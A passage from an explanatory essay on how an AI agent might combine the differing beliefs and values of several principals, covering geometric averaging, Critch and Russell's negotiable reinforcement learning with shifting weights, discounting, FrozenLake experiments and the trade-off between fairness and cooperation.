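Averaging also causes problems when new information arrives. In the three-state example, suppose the agent weights both parties' beliefs equally, and everyone learns that the true state is not state 3.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 after updating | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Party 2 after updating | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Agent that updates first and then averages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
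| Agent that averages first and then updates | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last two rows differ because party 1 gave a probability of 0.9 to what everyone has now learned, and party 2 gave it only 0.6. Updating the average has the same effect as averaging the updated beliefs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the party that predicted better gets more weight. An agent that goes back to equal weights ignores this difference in the parties' predictions.

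The order of averaging and updating can affect decisions. Dietrich changes the duel so that gentleman 2 doesn't mind losing and may have a superior weapon. An agent that averages the gentlemen's utilities and beliefs equally gives the duel an expected utility of −0.75, compared with 0 for no duel. If the agent updates the averaged beliefs after learning that there is no superior weapon, the duel's expected utility rises to 0.08. If it instead averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs, the expected utility is −0.19. An agent that averages updated beliefs would therefore plan, using its initial beliefs, to allow the duel if there is no superior weapon, but would abandon that plan after learning that there is none.

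One solution is for the agent to store its weights and update them by Bayes' rule. But it can't compute suitable weights from the parties' current beliefs alone, because parties can hold the same current beliefs after different track records of prediction. Dietrich notes that letting the weights vary with the parties' preferences doesn't solve the problem unless one party's beliefs get all the weight.

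His own solution is to combine beliefs geometrically. For each state, the agent raises each party's probability to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all states. With equal weights, states 1 and 2 both get √(0.6 × 0.2) = √(0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.346 before rescaling, so they are equally likely both before and after anyone rules out state 3. In general, learning that some states are false doesn't change the ratios between the remaining probabilities, so the agent gets the same result whether it combines or updates first.

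Dietrich proves that an agent meets four requirements exactly when it takes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and a geometric average of their beliefs. The agent must maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond continuously to the parties' preferences, and satisfy a very weak Pareto condition that applies only when the parties share all their beliefs. Dietrich assumes that the parties always consider at least one state in common possible, and that their values stay fixed while their beliefs may change. The theorem covers any number of states except two, and Harsanyi's theorem is the special case with a single state.

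Geometric averaging often violates the 2004 condition. Both parties gave the event involving the spinner a probability of 0.45, but geometric averaging gives it about 0.485. Dietrich conjectures that an agent can satisfy both conditions only by always adopting one party's beliefs.

The main objection to geometric averaging is that its result depends on how finely we describe the states. In the urn example, if the states specify the color of each ball, each person rules out every state in which their own ball is black. The geometric average then gives all the probability to two white balls, which is correct, although it departs from the probability of 0.1 that both people accept for an even total. But if the only states are "even" and "odd", the geometric average gives an even total a probability of 0.1. A linear average gives 0.1 under either description, so it is consistent but wrong.

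Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would use the most detailed states possible, and that people's own probabilities tend to shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail. That is a reasonable defense of geometric averaging as a theory of ideal agents, but it doesn't help an agent whose candidates use coarse world models. Geometric averaging also lets any party veto a state by giving it a probability of zero. The veto produces the right answer in the urn example because the zeros come from evidence. But a zero that comes from a faulty world model would rule out the state permanently, since no later observation could raise its probability.

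### Sets of beliefs

If each party has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, the agent may be able to avoid choosing a precise average. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed earlier that under semistrong Pareto, the agent can give weight to every party only if the parties' sets overlap. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a companion to Kurata and Nakamura's paper on lotteries, examines the dual condition, under which the agent must not rate option X at least as high as Y if no party does.

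The paper's example has two politicians, Ann and Bob, who consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for a state s. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in state s and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob −70 in state s and 30 otherwise. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither rates the status quo at least as high as the reform, because the reform would be worth 10 to Ann if s had a probability of 0.8 and 10 to Bob if s had a probability of 0.2. Under the dual condition, the agent therefore can't rate the status quo at least as high as the reform either. But the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 whether or not s occurs, so an agent that weights their utilities equally must prefer the status quo.

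The general result is more restrictive than the earlier impossibility theorems. Assuming independent prospects, the agent can give positive weight to the values of several parties only if those parties all have the same single probability distribution. Sharing a set of distributions isn't enough, because two parties can still rely on different distributions in the set.

The positive result applies the dual condition only to options for which the parties' rankings of the possible outcomes, and of mixtures of those outcomes, don't conflict. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. For any selection of one distribution from each party's set of beliefs, the agent's set must also contain some weighted average of the selected distributions.

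For example, suppose that the reform is worth 30 in state s and −70 otherwise to both politicians, so it is worthwhile only if s has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob considers 0.2 to 0.3, so neither rates the reform at least as high as the status quo. The ordinary Pareto condition, limited to shared values in the same way, only requires the agent's beliefs to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent could consider only 0.8 and support the reform. The dual condition forbids this. Because Ann considers 0.6 and Bob considers 0.3, it requires the agent to consider some probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reform is worse than the status quo at every such probability.

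Any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would satisfy the new requirement, so the agent could still have a complete ranking. It could not if Ann and Bob both considered every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, because picking 0.2 from both sets forces the agent to include 0.2, and picking 0.8 forces it to include 0.8. In general, the agent's set must include every distribution that all the parties consider plausible. If the agent also satisfies the limited Pareto condition and the parties all have the same set, it must adopt exactly that set. An agent that has to choose will then need another rule, such as keeping the status quo or judging each option by its lowest expected utility.

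### Value functions that come with world models

Suppose an agent has learned several candidate value functions, each together with a model of how the world works. It could apply each of these conditions to the candidates as if they were parties:

| Agreement that binds the agent | What the agent gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with accepted probabilities | a weighted sum of values and a linear average of world models | the models may agree on a probability that their combined evidence refutes |
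| Changes that some shared belief would support | a test for proposed changes, without a complete ranking | the test may rely on a state that every model excludes |
| Cases where the models agree completely, with Bayesian updating | a weighted sum of values and a geometric average of world models | the answer depends on how finely the models divide the states |
| Options whose outcomes the candidates rank alike, with the dual condition | a weighted sum of values and a range of beliefs | the range may be too wide to settle a choice |

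All the formulas in the table combine values in the way Harsanyi proposed and differ only in how they handle beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante conclude that we should choose an agent's beliefs and values separately, because choosing beliefs is a question about evidence and choosing values is an ethical question. They see no reason why one theorem should answer both.

To apply Harsanyi's theorem to the values alone, Pivato and Tchouante need gambles whose probabilities nobody seriously disputes. They use an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wanted to explain why we can assign probabilities to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. People may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, they will nearly agree that a digit far along in its decimal expansion has a 10 percent chance of being 0. Pivato and Tchouante require the agent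 to respect unanimity only for sequences of acts in which this disagreement shrinks to zero. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, but the condition doesn't restrict its beliefs. Private information doesn't undermine the result, because learning that tomorrow will be warm barely changes the probabilities of the distant digits.

This seems the best option for an agent that is unsure which candidate is right. Such an agent can test world models against observations, but it can't test values that way. With value weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent prefers a to b by 0.16 if it assigns E a probability of 0.9 based on its own evidence, and prefers b by the same amount if it assigns E a probability of 0.1. The candidates' unanimous preference for a affects the choice only if it is evidence about E.

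Separation works only if the agent can remove the beliefs from each value function. A function that gives a low score to "takes the highway" may have a traffic forecast built into it. Gambles with accepted probabilities won't reveal the forecast, because it is part of the outcome's score. The agent would have to describe outcomes in more detail, for example by including the travel time, and check whether the low score remains. Savage's theory assumes that outcomes are already described in enough detail, since it requires each outcome to have the same utility in every state.

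Principals may also object to an agent that replaces their beliefs with its own. Party 1 and party 2 each think a has an 80 percent chance of giving them what they want. If they can refuse to share an agent, they may reject one that chooses b or is indifferent between a and b, however good its evidence about E.

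## Pareto-optimal policies for principals with different beliefs

Principals who don't want the agent to replace their beliefs can instead choose a policy together before the agent acts, each judging it by their own model of the world. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if no other policy would be better for both principals, the agent must still maximize a weighted sum. But as the agent makes observations, the weights shift towards the principal who predicted those observations better.

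Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had in mind companies or countries that might share a powerful AI system, and couples who share a household robot. If they can't agree on a policy, each may build or buy their own. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a policy that every party prefers to a simple compromise could make sharing more attractive than racing. Critch revised the work with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their version, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), presents it as a correction to Harsanyi's theorem for principals with different beliefs. A later version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), adds experiments in a small grid world.

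### One policy and two models of the world

All three papers describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, which the agent can't see directly. The agent gets an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then takes an action. The current state and the action determine the probability of each next state. A household robot, for example, may have a camera image of a hallway but no direct knowledge of who is at home.

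Each principal has their own POMDP for the same task, which contains their utility function and their probabilities for the starting state, state transitions and observations. The utility function scores the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps. The principals must agree on the possible actions and observations and on the number of steps, so that both can evaluate any policy, but they don't have to agree on what the states are. For example, one principal may think a blurry image means that somebody ran past the camera, while the other, whose model has no states in which anyone runs, may think the lens is dirty.

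The agent remembers the whole history of observations and actions, and its policy can depend on all of it. It also has both models from the start, so a NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper objected that this is planning rather than reinforcement learning.

The principals' beliefs and the policy are common knowledge. Critch and Russell call the assumption about beliefs critical. People learn from each other's positions when they bargain, and the assumption means that this learning has ended. Each principal knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to change their own. By Aumann's theorem, ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same priors could not still disagree at this point, so the principals must have different priors or reason imperfectly.

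### Betting on the color of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to a whole cake. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red and 10 percent sure that it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

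If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer this policy to an even split, although it is a bet on a color that neither of them cares about.

Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, since each expects to win. It also fails the no-betting test from the previous section, because no shared belief could make both prefer the bet. Under any shared belief, their expected values from the bet would add up to 30, compared with 40 for the even split.

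A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it evenly scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's color, so the robot's choice doesn't either. It gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between.

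At the borderline values of r, the robot could use the color to break a tie. If r is exactly 2/3, it is indifferent between giving Alice everything and splitting the cake, so it could do one when the cake is red and the other when it is green. Bob would still never get more than half, so he can't expect more than 20. If r is 1/3, Alice can't expect more than 20, for the same reason. Every robot with fixed weights therefore gives at least one of them an expected utility of 20 or less, instead of the 27 from the bet.

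The bet is worthwhile only if they disagree strongly enough. If Alice gave red a probability of 60 percent and Bob gave it 40 percent, each would expect only 18 from the bet and would prefer the even split. A whole cake is worth only one and a half times as much as half a cake, so each must be more than two thirds sure of winning to prefer the bet.

### Why the weights change

The derivation starts from the pairs of values that the principals expect from each policy. The robot has three possible actions for each of two colors, which makes nine policies without randomization. It can also choose one of them at random before it sees the cake and then stick to it, so the set of achievable pairs is convex. Stiennon's separation argument then applies, and a Pareto-optimal policy must maximize

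w1·E1[u1] + w2·E2[u2]

for some non-negative weights that are not both zero. E1 is the expected value according to principal 1's model and E2 is the expected value according to principal 2's.

With the 90 percent and 10 percent beliefs, the bet dominates four of the nine policies, including the even split. The other five are each optimal for some range of weights:

| If red | If green | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Optimal when w1/w2 is |
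|---|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 | at least 18 |
| all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 | 4.5 to 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 | 2/9 to 4.5 |
| split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 | 1/18 to 2/9 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 | at most 1/18 |

A fixed pair of weights describes the robot's choice of policy, as long as each expectation uses its principal's initial beliefs. But this doesn't yet determine how the robot should choose an action after making an observation.

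Critch combines the two POMDPs into a single decision problem. Before the first step, a coin lands on 1 with probability w1 and on 2 with probability w2, where w1 + w2 = 1. If it lands on i, the world behaves as principal i's model describes and the agent's payoff is ui. The agent never sees the coin. Its expected payoff from a policy equals the weighted sum above, so a policy maximizes that sum if and only if it is optimal for the combined problem.

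The combined problem has one set of probabilities and one payoff, so the ordinary theory of optimal decisions applies. After each history, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming it will also choose optimally later. We can therefore find the policy by starting at the last step and working backward.

The agent's observations are evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on 1 is now proportional to

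W1 = w1 × P1(observations so far, given the actions so far),

and the probability that it landed on 2 is proportional to W2, which has the same form. The probabilities that the policy gives to the agent's actions are the same under both models, so they cancel out. If the agent chose to open a door, that choice isn't evidence for either model, but what it saw behind the door may be.

Putting these steps together, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

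W1·E1[u1 | history, action] + W2·E2[u2 | history, action].

In the recursion shared by all three papers, the agent uses each principal's own model, updated on the history, to judge how well an action serves that principal. Each principal's current weight is their initial weight multiplied by the probability they assigned to the agent's observations so far.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of ½ each and the robot sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for giving Alice or Bob the whole cake are swapped. The robot therefore carries out the bet without a separate instruction.

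With beliefs of 60 and 40 percent, the weights after a red cake are 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice everything scores only 18, so the robot splits the cake. But if the initial weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal, the same small disagreement affects the outcome. A red cake raises Alice's share of the weight to about 0.69, so she gets the whole cake, while a green one makes the weights equal, so the robot splits it.

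If a principal gave the observations zero probability, that principal's weight falls to zero and can't recover. If both principals did, both terms of the formula are zero and the agent may do anything. Its choice doesn't affect either principal's evaluation of the policy, because neither expected that history to occur.

When the principals have the same beliefs, both assign the same probability to the observations. W1 and W2 then stay in the ratio of the initial weights, and the two expectations use the same probabilities, so the agent maximizes the expected value of w1u1 + w2u2, which is Harsanyi's formula.

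The weights also stay the same if the principals disagree only about things the agent doesn't observe. For example, if the agent has to choose between acts a and b before learning whether E occurs, it chooses a, as both principals want.

### What the hidden coin assumes

The policy escapes the impossibility theorems by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state, an approach Mongin found unimpressive. With equal initial weights, a whole cake for Alice contributes ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 to the total if the cake is red and 1.5 if it is green. The recursion also describes how such an agent responds to evidence.

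If we count the coin as part of the state of the world, we can also describe the agent's beliefs, which are strange. It acts as if one of the two principals is right about both the facts and the values. It gives no probability to mixed cases, such as a world in which principal 1 is right about the facts but principal 2's utility function is correct. These cases made unanimity unreliable for parties with conflicting beliefs.

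Critch says the coin is a fiction and that treating questions of fact and value together in this way is often considered an error. The principals may keep the two entirely separate and update only their beliefs when they get new evidence. He also suggests that a person who roughly followed such a policy might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

When principals bargain over a shared agent, the fiction doesn't undermine the derivation, because it is only a way of computing a policy that they both want. But if an agent uses the recursion when it is unsure which of several learned value functions is right, it needs some reason to think that good predictions about cakes are evidence about who ought to get them, because the recursion treats them that way.

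### Ties and two definitions of Pareto optimality

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if every policy that is better for one principal is worse for another. They state that these are exactly the policies that maximize a weighted sum with non-negative weights. This isn't quite right when one of the weights is zero.

Suppose the robot can also give Bob a cookie worth 5 to him when Alice gets the whole cake. With a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, withholding the cookie maximizes the weighted sum, because Alice gets 30 either way. But withholding it isn't Pareto-optimal by their definition, since Bob would be better off with the cookie and Alice no worse off.

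Critch's first version and the 2018 paper use a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless some other policy is better for both principals. Withholding the cookie then counts as Pareto-optimal, and the equivalence holds. We could also keep the stronger definition and require both weights to be positive. This works here because there are finitely many steps, actions and observations, so the achievable pairs form a polygon, and every undominated pair is optimal for some positive weights.

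Ties also occur when both weights are positive. If w1/w2 is 4.5, the bet and the policy worth (29, 18) have the same score, and so does every lottery between them. If Bob could get 20 by refusing to share the robot, he would reject the policy worth (29, 18), although the recursion allows it. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the boundary of the achievable set becomes curved. Each pair of weights would then select a single point.

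The recursion does not determine the initial weights either, so the principals still have to bargain over them. Even a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, with weights of 1 and 0.

### How fast the weights shift

Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and each person's total utility is the sum of their daily utilities. Alice thinks each cake has a 90 percent chance of being red, independently of the others, and Bob thinks the chance is 10 percent. Each red cake multiplies the ratio W1/W2 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each green one divides it by 9. If the initial weights are equal, three red cakes in a row raise the ratio to 729, which gives Alice more than 99.8 percent of the weight.

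The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever the ratio is above 2, which here means it has seen more red cakes than green ones, counting the current one. It gives Bob the whole cake when it has seen more green ones, and splits the cake when the numbers are equal. So if the first two cakes are red and the third is green, Alice gets all of the third cake as well.

Both principals expect to do better under the recursion than from a series of separate daily bets. Separate bets are worth 27 a day to each. Under the recursion, each expects 27 on the first day, 27.9 on the second and about 29.2 on the third, because each is increasingly confident of being ahead.

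Small disagreements also add up. With beliefs of 60 and 40 percent, each red cake multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, so the robot splits the first cake whatever its color. But two red cakes bring the ratio to 2.25, so Alice gets all of the second one. Each of them expects 20.4 on the second day, slightly more than from another even split.

In the long run, how fast Alice's lead grows depends on the actual colors of the cakes. If 90 percent are red, as she expects, her lead in the first example grows by an average factor of about 5.8 per cake and reaches 99 to 1 after about three cakes. With the milder beliefs, if 60 percent are red, the average factor is about 1.08, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 57 cakes.

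The initial weights matter less as observations accumulate. Suppose Bob's strong bargaining position gives him 99 percent of the initial weight. With the stronger beliefs, three red cakes still put Alice ahead by about 7 to 1. A principal who is confident in their predictions may therefore accept a low initial weight, expecting to gain most of the control later.

Economists had already found the same pattern in financial markets, where people with different beliefs trade. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through an example with two people who have logarithmic utility. Each person's share of consumption equals the probability that a Bayesian observer would assign to that person's model of the world. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility and the robot could cut the cake anywhere, the robot would give Alice 90 percent of the first cake when that cake was red,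 instead of switching abruptly between giving her half and all of it.

In such markets, wealth moves to the trader whose probabilities are closer to the true ones, even if neither trader is right. Relative entropy measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of the true probability minus the logarithm of the trader's probability. The difference between two traders' relative entropies gives the average speed of the shift.

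In the cake example, suppose 60 percent of the cakes are red. Alice's estimate of 90 percent is much too high, but Bob's 10 percent is further off, so Alice ends up with nearly all the weight. If Bob had said 50 percent, he would have ended up with nearly all of it. Alice would still be right that red is more common, but each red cake would multiply her weight relative to Bob's by only 1.8, and each green one would divide it by 5. If exactly half the cakes are red and the estimates are 90 and 10 percent, both are equally far off, so the weights keep swinging from one extreme to the other without settling.

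### Candidates that discount the future differently

The weights also have to change when the candidates agree on all the facts but value the future differently. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward counts for 90 percent as much if it comes one step later. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play at each step. One candidate assigns 0.5 to each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other assigns 0.3 to each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With both weights equal to 1, the possible plans have these values:

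| Plan | Value of the play | Value of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent uses the same weights tomorrow, it faces the same table and decides to play for one more day. It does this every day, so it never works and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

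Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that the agent and the candidates maximize expected utility, that the agent satisfies Pareto indifference, that its preferences today about what to do tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow, and that every candidate has some influence. These conditions can't all hold with fixed weights if the candidates' discount factors differ.

The main step of the proof compares two plans that are the same today and differ from tomorrow on. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be the differences between the plans in the candidates' values, as measured tomorrow, and let γ1 and γ2 be the candidates' discount factors. By today's weighted sum, the difference between the plans is w1γ1Δ1 + w2γ2Δ2. If the agent has the same weights tomorrow and a discount factor of γ, the difference is γ(w1Δ1 + w2Δ2). The two must be equal, so

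w1(γ − γ1)Δ1 + w2(γ − γ2)Δ2 = 0.

This is the equation behind the impossibility theorem for beliefs, with discount factors in place of probabilities. Again, we can choose plans that matter to only one candidate, so each term has to be zero. Therefore, either the discount factors are equal or one candidate has no weight.

The solution is also similar. After each step, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by that candidate's discount factor. In the example, the weight of play falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first step, and the weight of work from 1 to 0.9. On the second day, a step of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a step of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts working, as it had planned. The gap grows after that, so the agent never goes back to playing.

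The agent's combined reward for playing depends on what has already happened as well as on the current state and action. In Pitis's terms, this reward is non-Markovian even though each candidate's own reward is Markovian. The agent doesn't have to store its whole history, only one running number for each candidate, just as the robot needs only the probability that each principal assigned to the robot's observations so far.

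*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies the same problem for two principals who receive identical rewards. In one example, Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and Bob has one of 1/3, so Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles at every step. Their agent has to decide how long to stay in one state before moving to another, and the best number of steps depends on both discount factors.

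Principals with different beliefs each expect the weights to move in their own favor, whereas if candidates have different discount factors, everyone knows in advance that the weights will move towards the more patient one. This is still a good trade by the impatient candidate's standard, because the policy favors it more early on and it places little value on later outcomes.

Pitis is uneasy about letting the initial weights settle the agent's plans forever, because preferences can change and later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He proposes moving the weights partway back towards current preferences at each step, which gives up strict consistency over time. In a variation of the example, the taste for play gradually changes into a taste for playing once every ten steps. An agent that keeps 95 percent of its accumulated weights at each step plays once, works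 for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps. By the standards of the first day, this plan has a value of 3.163, slightly less than the original plan's 3.2.

Beliefs and patience can also work against each other. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in a Pareto-optimal allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which consumers survive in the long run and which end up with nothing. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives the formula for traders whose utility is a discounted sum over time. A trader's weight after t steps is their initial weight, times their discount factor to the power t, times the probability they assigned to the events so far.

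Suppose 60 percent of the cakes are red, as Alice expects, while Bob expects 40 percent. Her better predictions raise her odds by about 8 percent per cake on average. But if her discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.99, the difference in patience lowers her odds by about 9 percent per cake. Together, these effects lower her odds by about 1.4 percent per cake on average, so Bob eventually gets almost all the weight even though Alice was right about the cakes.

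## What happens when the policy settles the bets

Desai and colleagues tested the recursion on FrozenLake, a small computer game in which an agent walks across a grid towards a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery and each move has a 20 percent chance of taking the agent to a neighboring square it didn't choose. The agent always sees where it is, so it is unsure only which principal's model is right.

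Desai and colleagues computed the policy by point-based value iteration, which works out the best action for a sample of possible beliefs. They used a sample of 331 beliefs, then ran the policy once in each principal's world.

In the first run every move succeeded, as principal 1 expected. The agent first headed towards goal 2 in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight moves, and it turned downwards, towards goal 1. Principal 2's model gives eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while principal 1's model gives them a probability of 1. The eight moves therefore multiplied principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by about 6.

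In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1's model assigned this a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. If the model had instead assigned failure a 1 percent chance, the failed move would have divided principal 1's relative weight by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

### Why a losing principal might quit

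Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect from the agent. At each point along the path, they simulated 100 continuations in that principal's own model and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and then dropped sharply. Principal 1's dropped sharply as soon as the first move failed.

Principal 2 still had some hope after the turn, because a single slip would send the agent back towards goal 2. With four moves left before goal 1, principal 2 would put the chance of a slip at 59 percent. Principal 1 had no such hope. A principal without hope may want to end the cooperation, and this can also happen with cakes. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide five cakes, and the first three are red. Alice's weight is then 729 times Bob's. Even two green cakes would leave it at 9 times Bob's, so Bob will get nothing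 from the last two cakes whatever their color. If he could withdraw and insist on half of each, he would gain 40 units.

Critch and Russell therefore suggest that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided that the principals stay willing to uphold a contract after it has settled the bets. Their model does not cover a principal who can still switch off or modify the agent, and they leave that case to future work.

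FrozenLake is only an early demonstration that the computed policy changes goals when the theorem implies it should, in a world with few squares and two very simple models. Reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more experiments, worlds in which the agent can't see the state, and more varied applications. One doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement that gives up some possible gains.

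### Feigned doubt

Another reviewer liked that principals seem to have a reason to report a model that predicts well, which would prevent cheating. The cake example shows that principals don't always benefit from reporting honestly.

Suppose Alice, who is really 90 percent sure of red, claims to find both colors equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers. The robot gives someone the whole cake only when the ratio is above 2, so it splits this one. By her real beliefs Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. Bob can do the same. With equal initial weights, their expected utilities by their real beliefs (Alice's first) are:

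| | Bob is honest | Bob feigns doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice feigns doubt | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

The principals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by feigning doubt whatever the other does, but if both do it, they lose the bet they both wanted. Critch had listed honest reporting as an open problem in 2017, and added that a principal might also exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement, to get a higher initial weight.

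### The bet under a shared belief

The cake bet, a case of spurious unanimity, fails the no-betting test because Alice accepts it only if the probability of red is at least 2/3, and Bob only if it is at most 1/3. It is also a worse bet than the one on the price of oil that Gilboa and colleagues describe. The oil bettors would each break even on average if they both gave a high price a probability of ½. If Alice and Bob both gave red that probability, each would expect 15 from the bet instead of 20, because the second half of a cake is worth less than the first.

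A policy can respond to the color without being a bet. Suppose a whole red cake is worth 50 to Alice and a whole green one is worth 50 to Bob, with the other values unchanged. Giving red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob is then worth 25 to each at a shared probability of ½, so it passes the test. A robot with fixed equal weights would choose this policy too. A robot needs shifting weights only for the part of a policy that exploits the disagreement.

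Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, prove that exploiting disagreement is wasteful when judged by the true probabilities. They assume that people benefit less from each further unit of consumption. If two people disagree about the probability of some history, and both consume something, then an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. This is because an allocation that is optimal by their own beliefs must give each person a larger share in the histories that this person considers relatively likely. If everyone used the true probabilities, shares would not differ for this reason, and with a constant total to divide, each person's share at a given date would be the same in every history.

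The same is true of the cakes. If 90 percent of them are red, the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3 on average. A robot that ignored the color, gave Alice everything with probability 0.7 and otherwise split the cake evenly would give Alice 27 and Bob 6. A similar improvement exists for any true probability of red other than 0 or 1, but the robot has to know roughly what that probability is. Always splitting the cake evenly doesn't require this knowledge, but it is better than the bet for both people only if the true probability of red is between 1/3 and 2/3.

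### Cooperation against fairness

In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch said "the paper is not normative". He called the theorem partly a negative result, because he expects bad outcomes from the process it describes. He thinks the theorem reveals a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

The argument for settling bets is that it makes cooperation more likely. Each principal compares the shared policy with the best they could do alone. If the policy leaves gains unclaimed, someone may do worse under it than alone, and the deal fails unnecessarily. For example, if Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying their own robot, they would reject an even split but accept the bet. Critch's larger worry is that countries that can't agree on a shared AI system might fight over the technology. Some unfairness between willing partners looks acceptable compared with a war.

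The policy is unfair to whoever is mistaken. Critch imagined a case in which he agreed to the interview because he assumed the recording software was safe, while Filan knew it violated people's privacy. Critch would cooperate because of his mistake and be harmed by it. A long-running AI system could settle a small bet like this at every step, so a principal with inaccurate beliefs would steadily lose influence. When asked how the paper might do harm, Critch said that people might adopt the formula because it looked excellent by their own beliefs, and that some of them might be badly hurt. He had no theorem for the right balance.

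His software example doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs, because Filan would be hiding his. If the guest knew that his host expected a breach of privacy, he could ask why. Open disagreement makes consent more meaningful, but it doesn't remove the problem. Blume and colleagues describe a population divided into many equal groups. A proposal would benefit each group in only one state, a different one for each group, and each group is certain that its own state will occur. Everyone supports the proposal, even though everyone knows that it will harm all the groups but one. Principals spending their own money may be entitled to make such a bet, but it is harder to accept when they are governments deciding for millions of people who never agreed to it.

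### Should the principals still disagree?

Aumann's agreement theorem suggests that bets like this shouldn't arise between rational people who share a prior and whose current beliefs are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Bob can infer something about what Alice has seen from her confidence in red, and she can learn from his reaction in turn. This exchange can't end with a disagreement that is common knowledge between them.

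When Filan asked Critch about this, Critch rejected both assumptions. People differ in their genes and cultures, and whatever counts as a person's prior forms before they have talked to most other people. He also doubted that disagreements are ever really common knowledge. Two people who argue about privacy from AI systems may conclude that they disagree about whether users will end up distressed, without noticing that they mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, people who keep talking can always find some confusion or difference in information they had missed.

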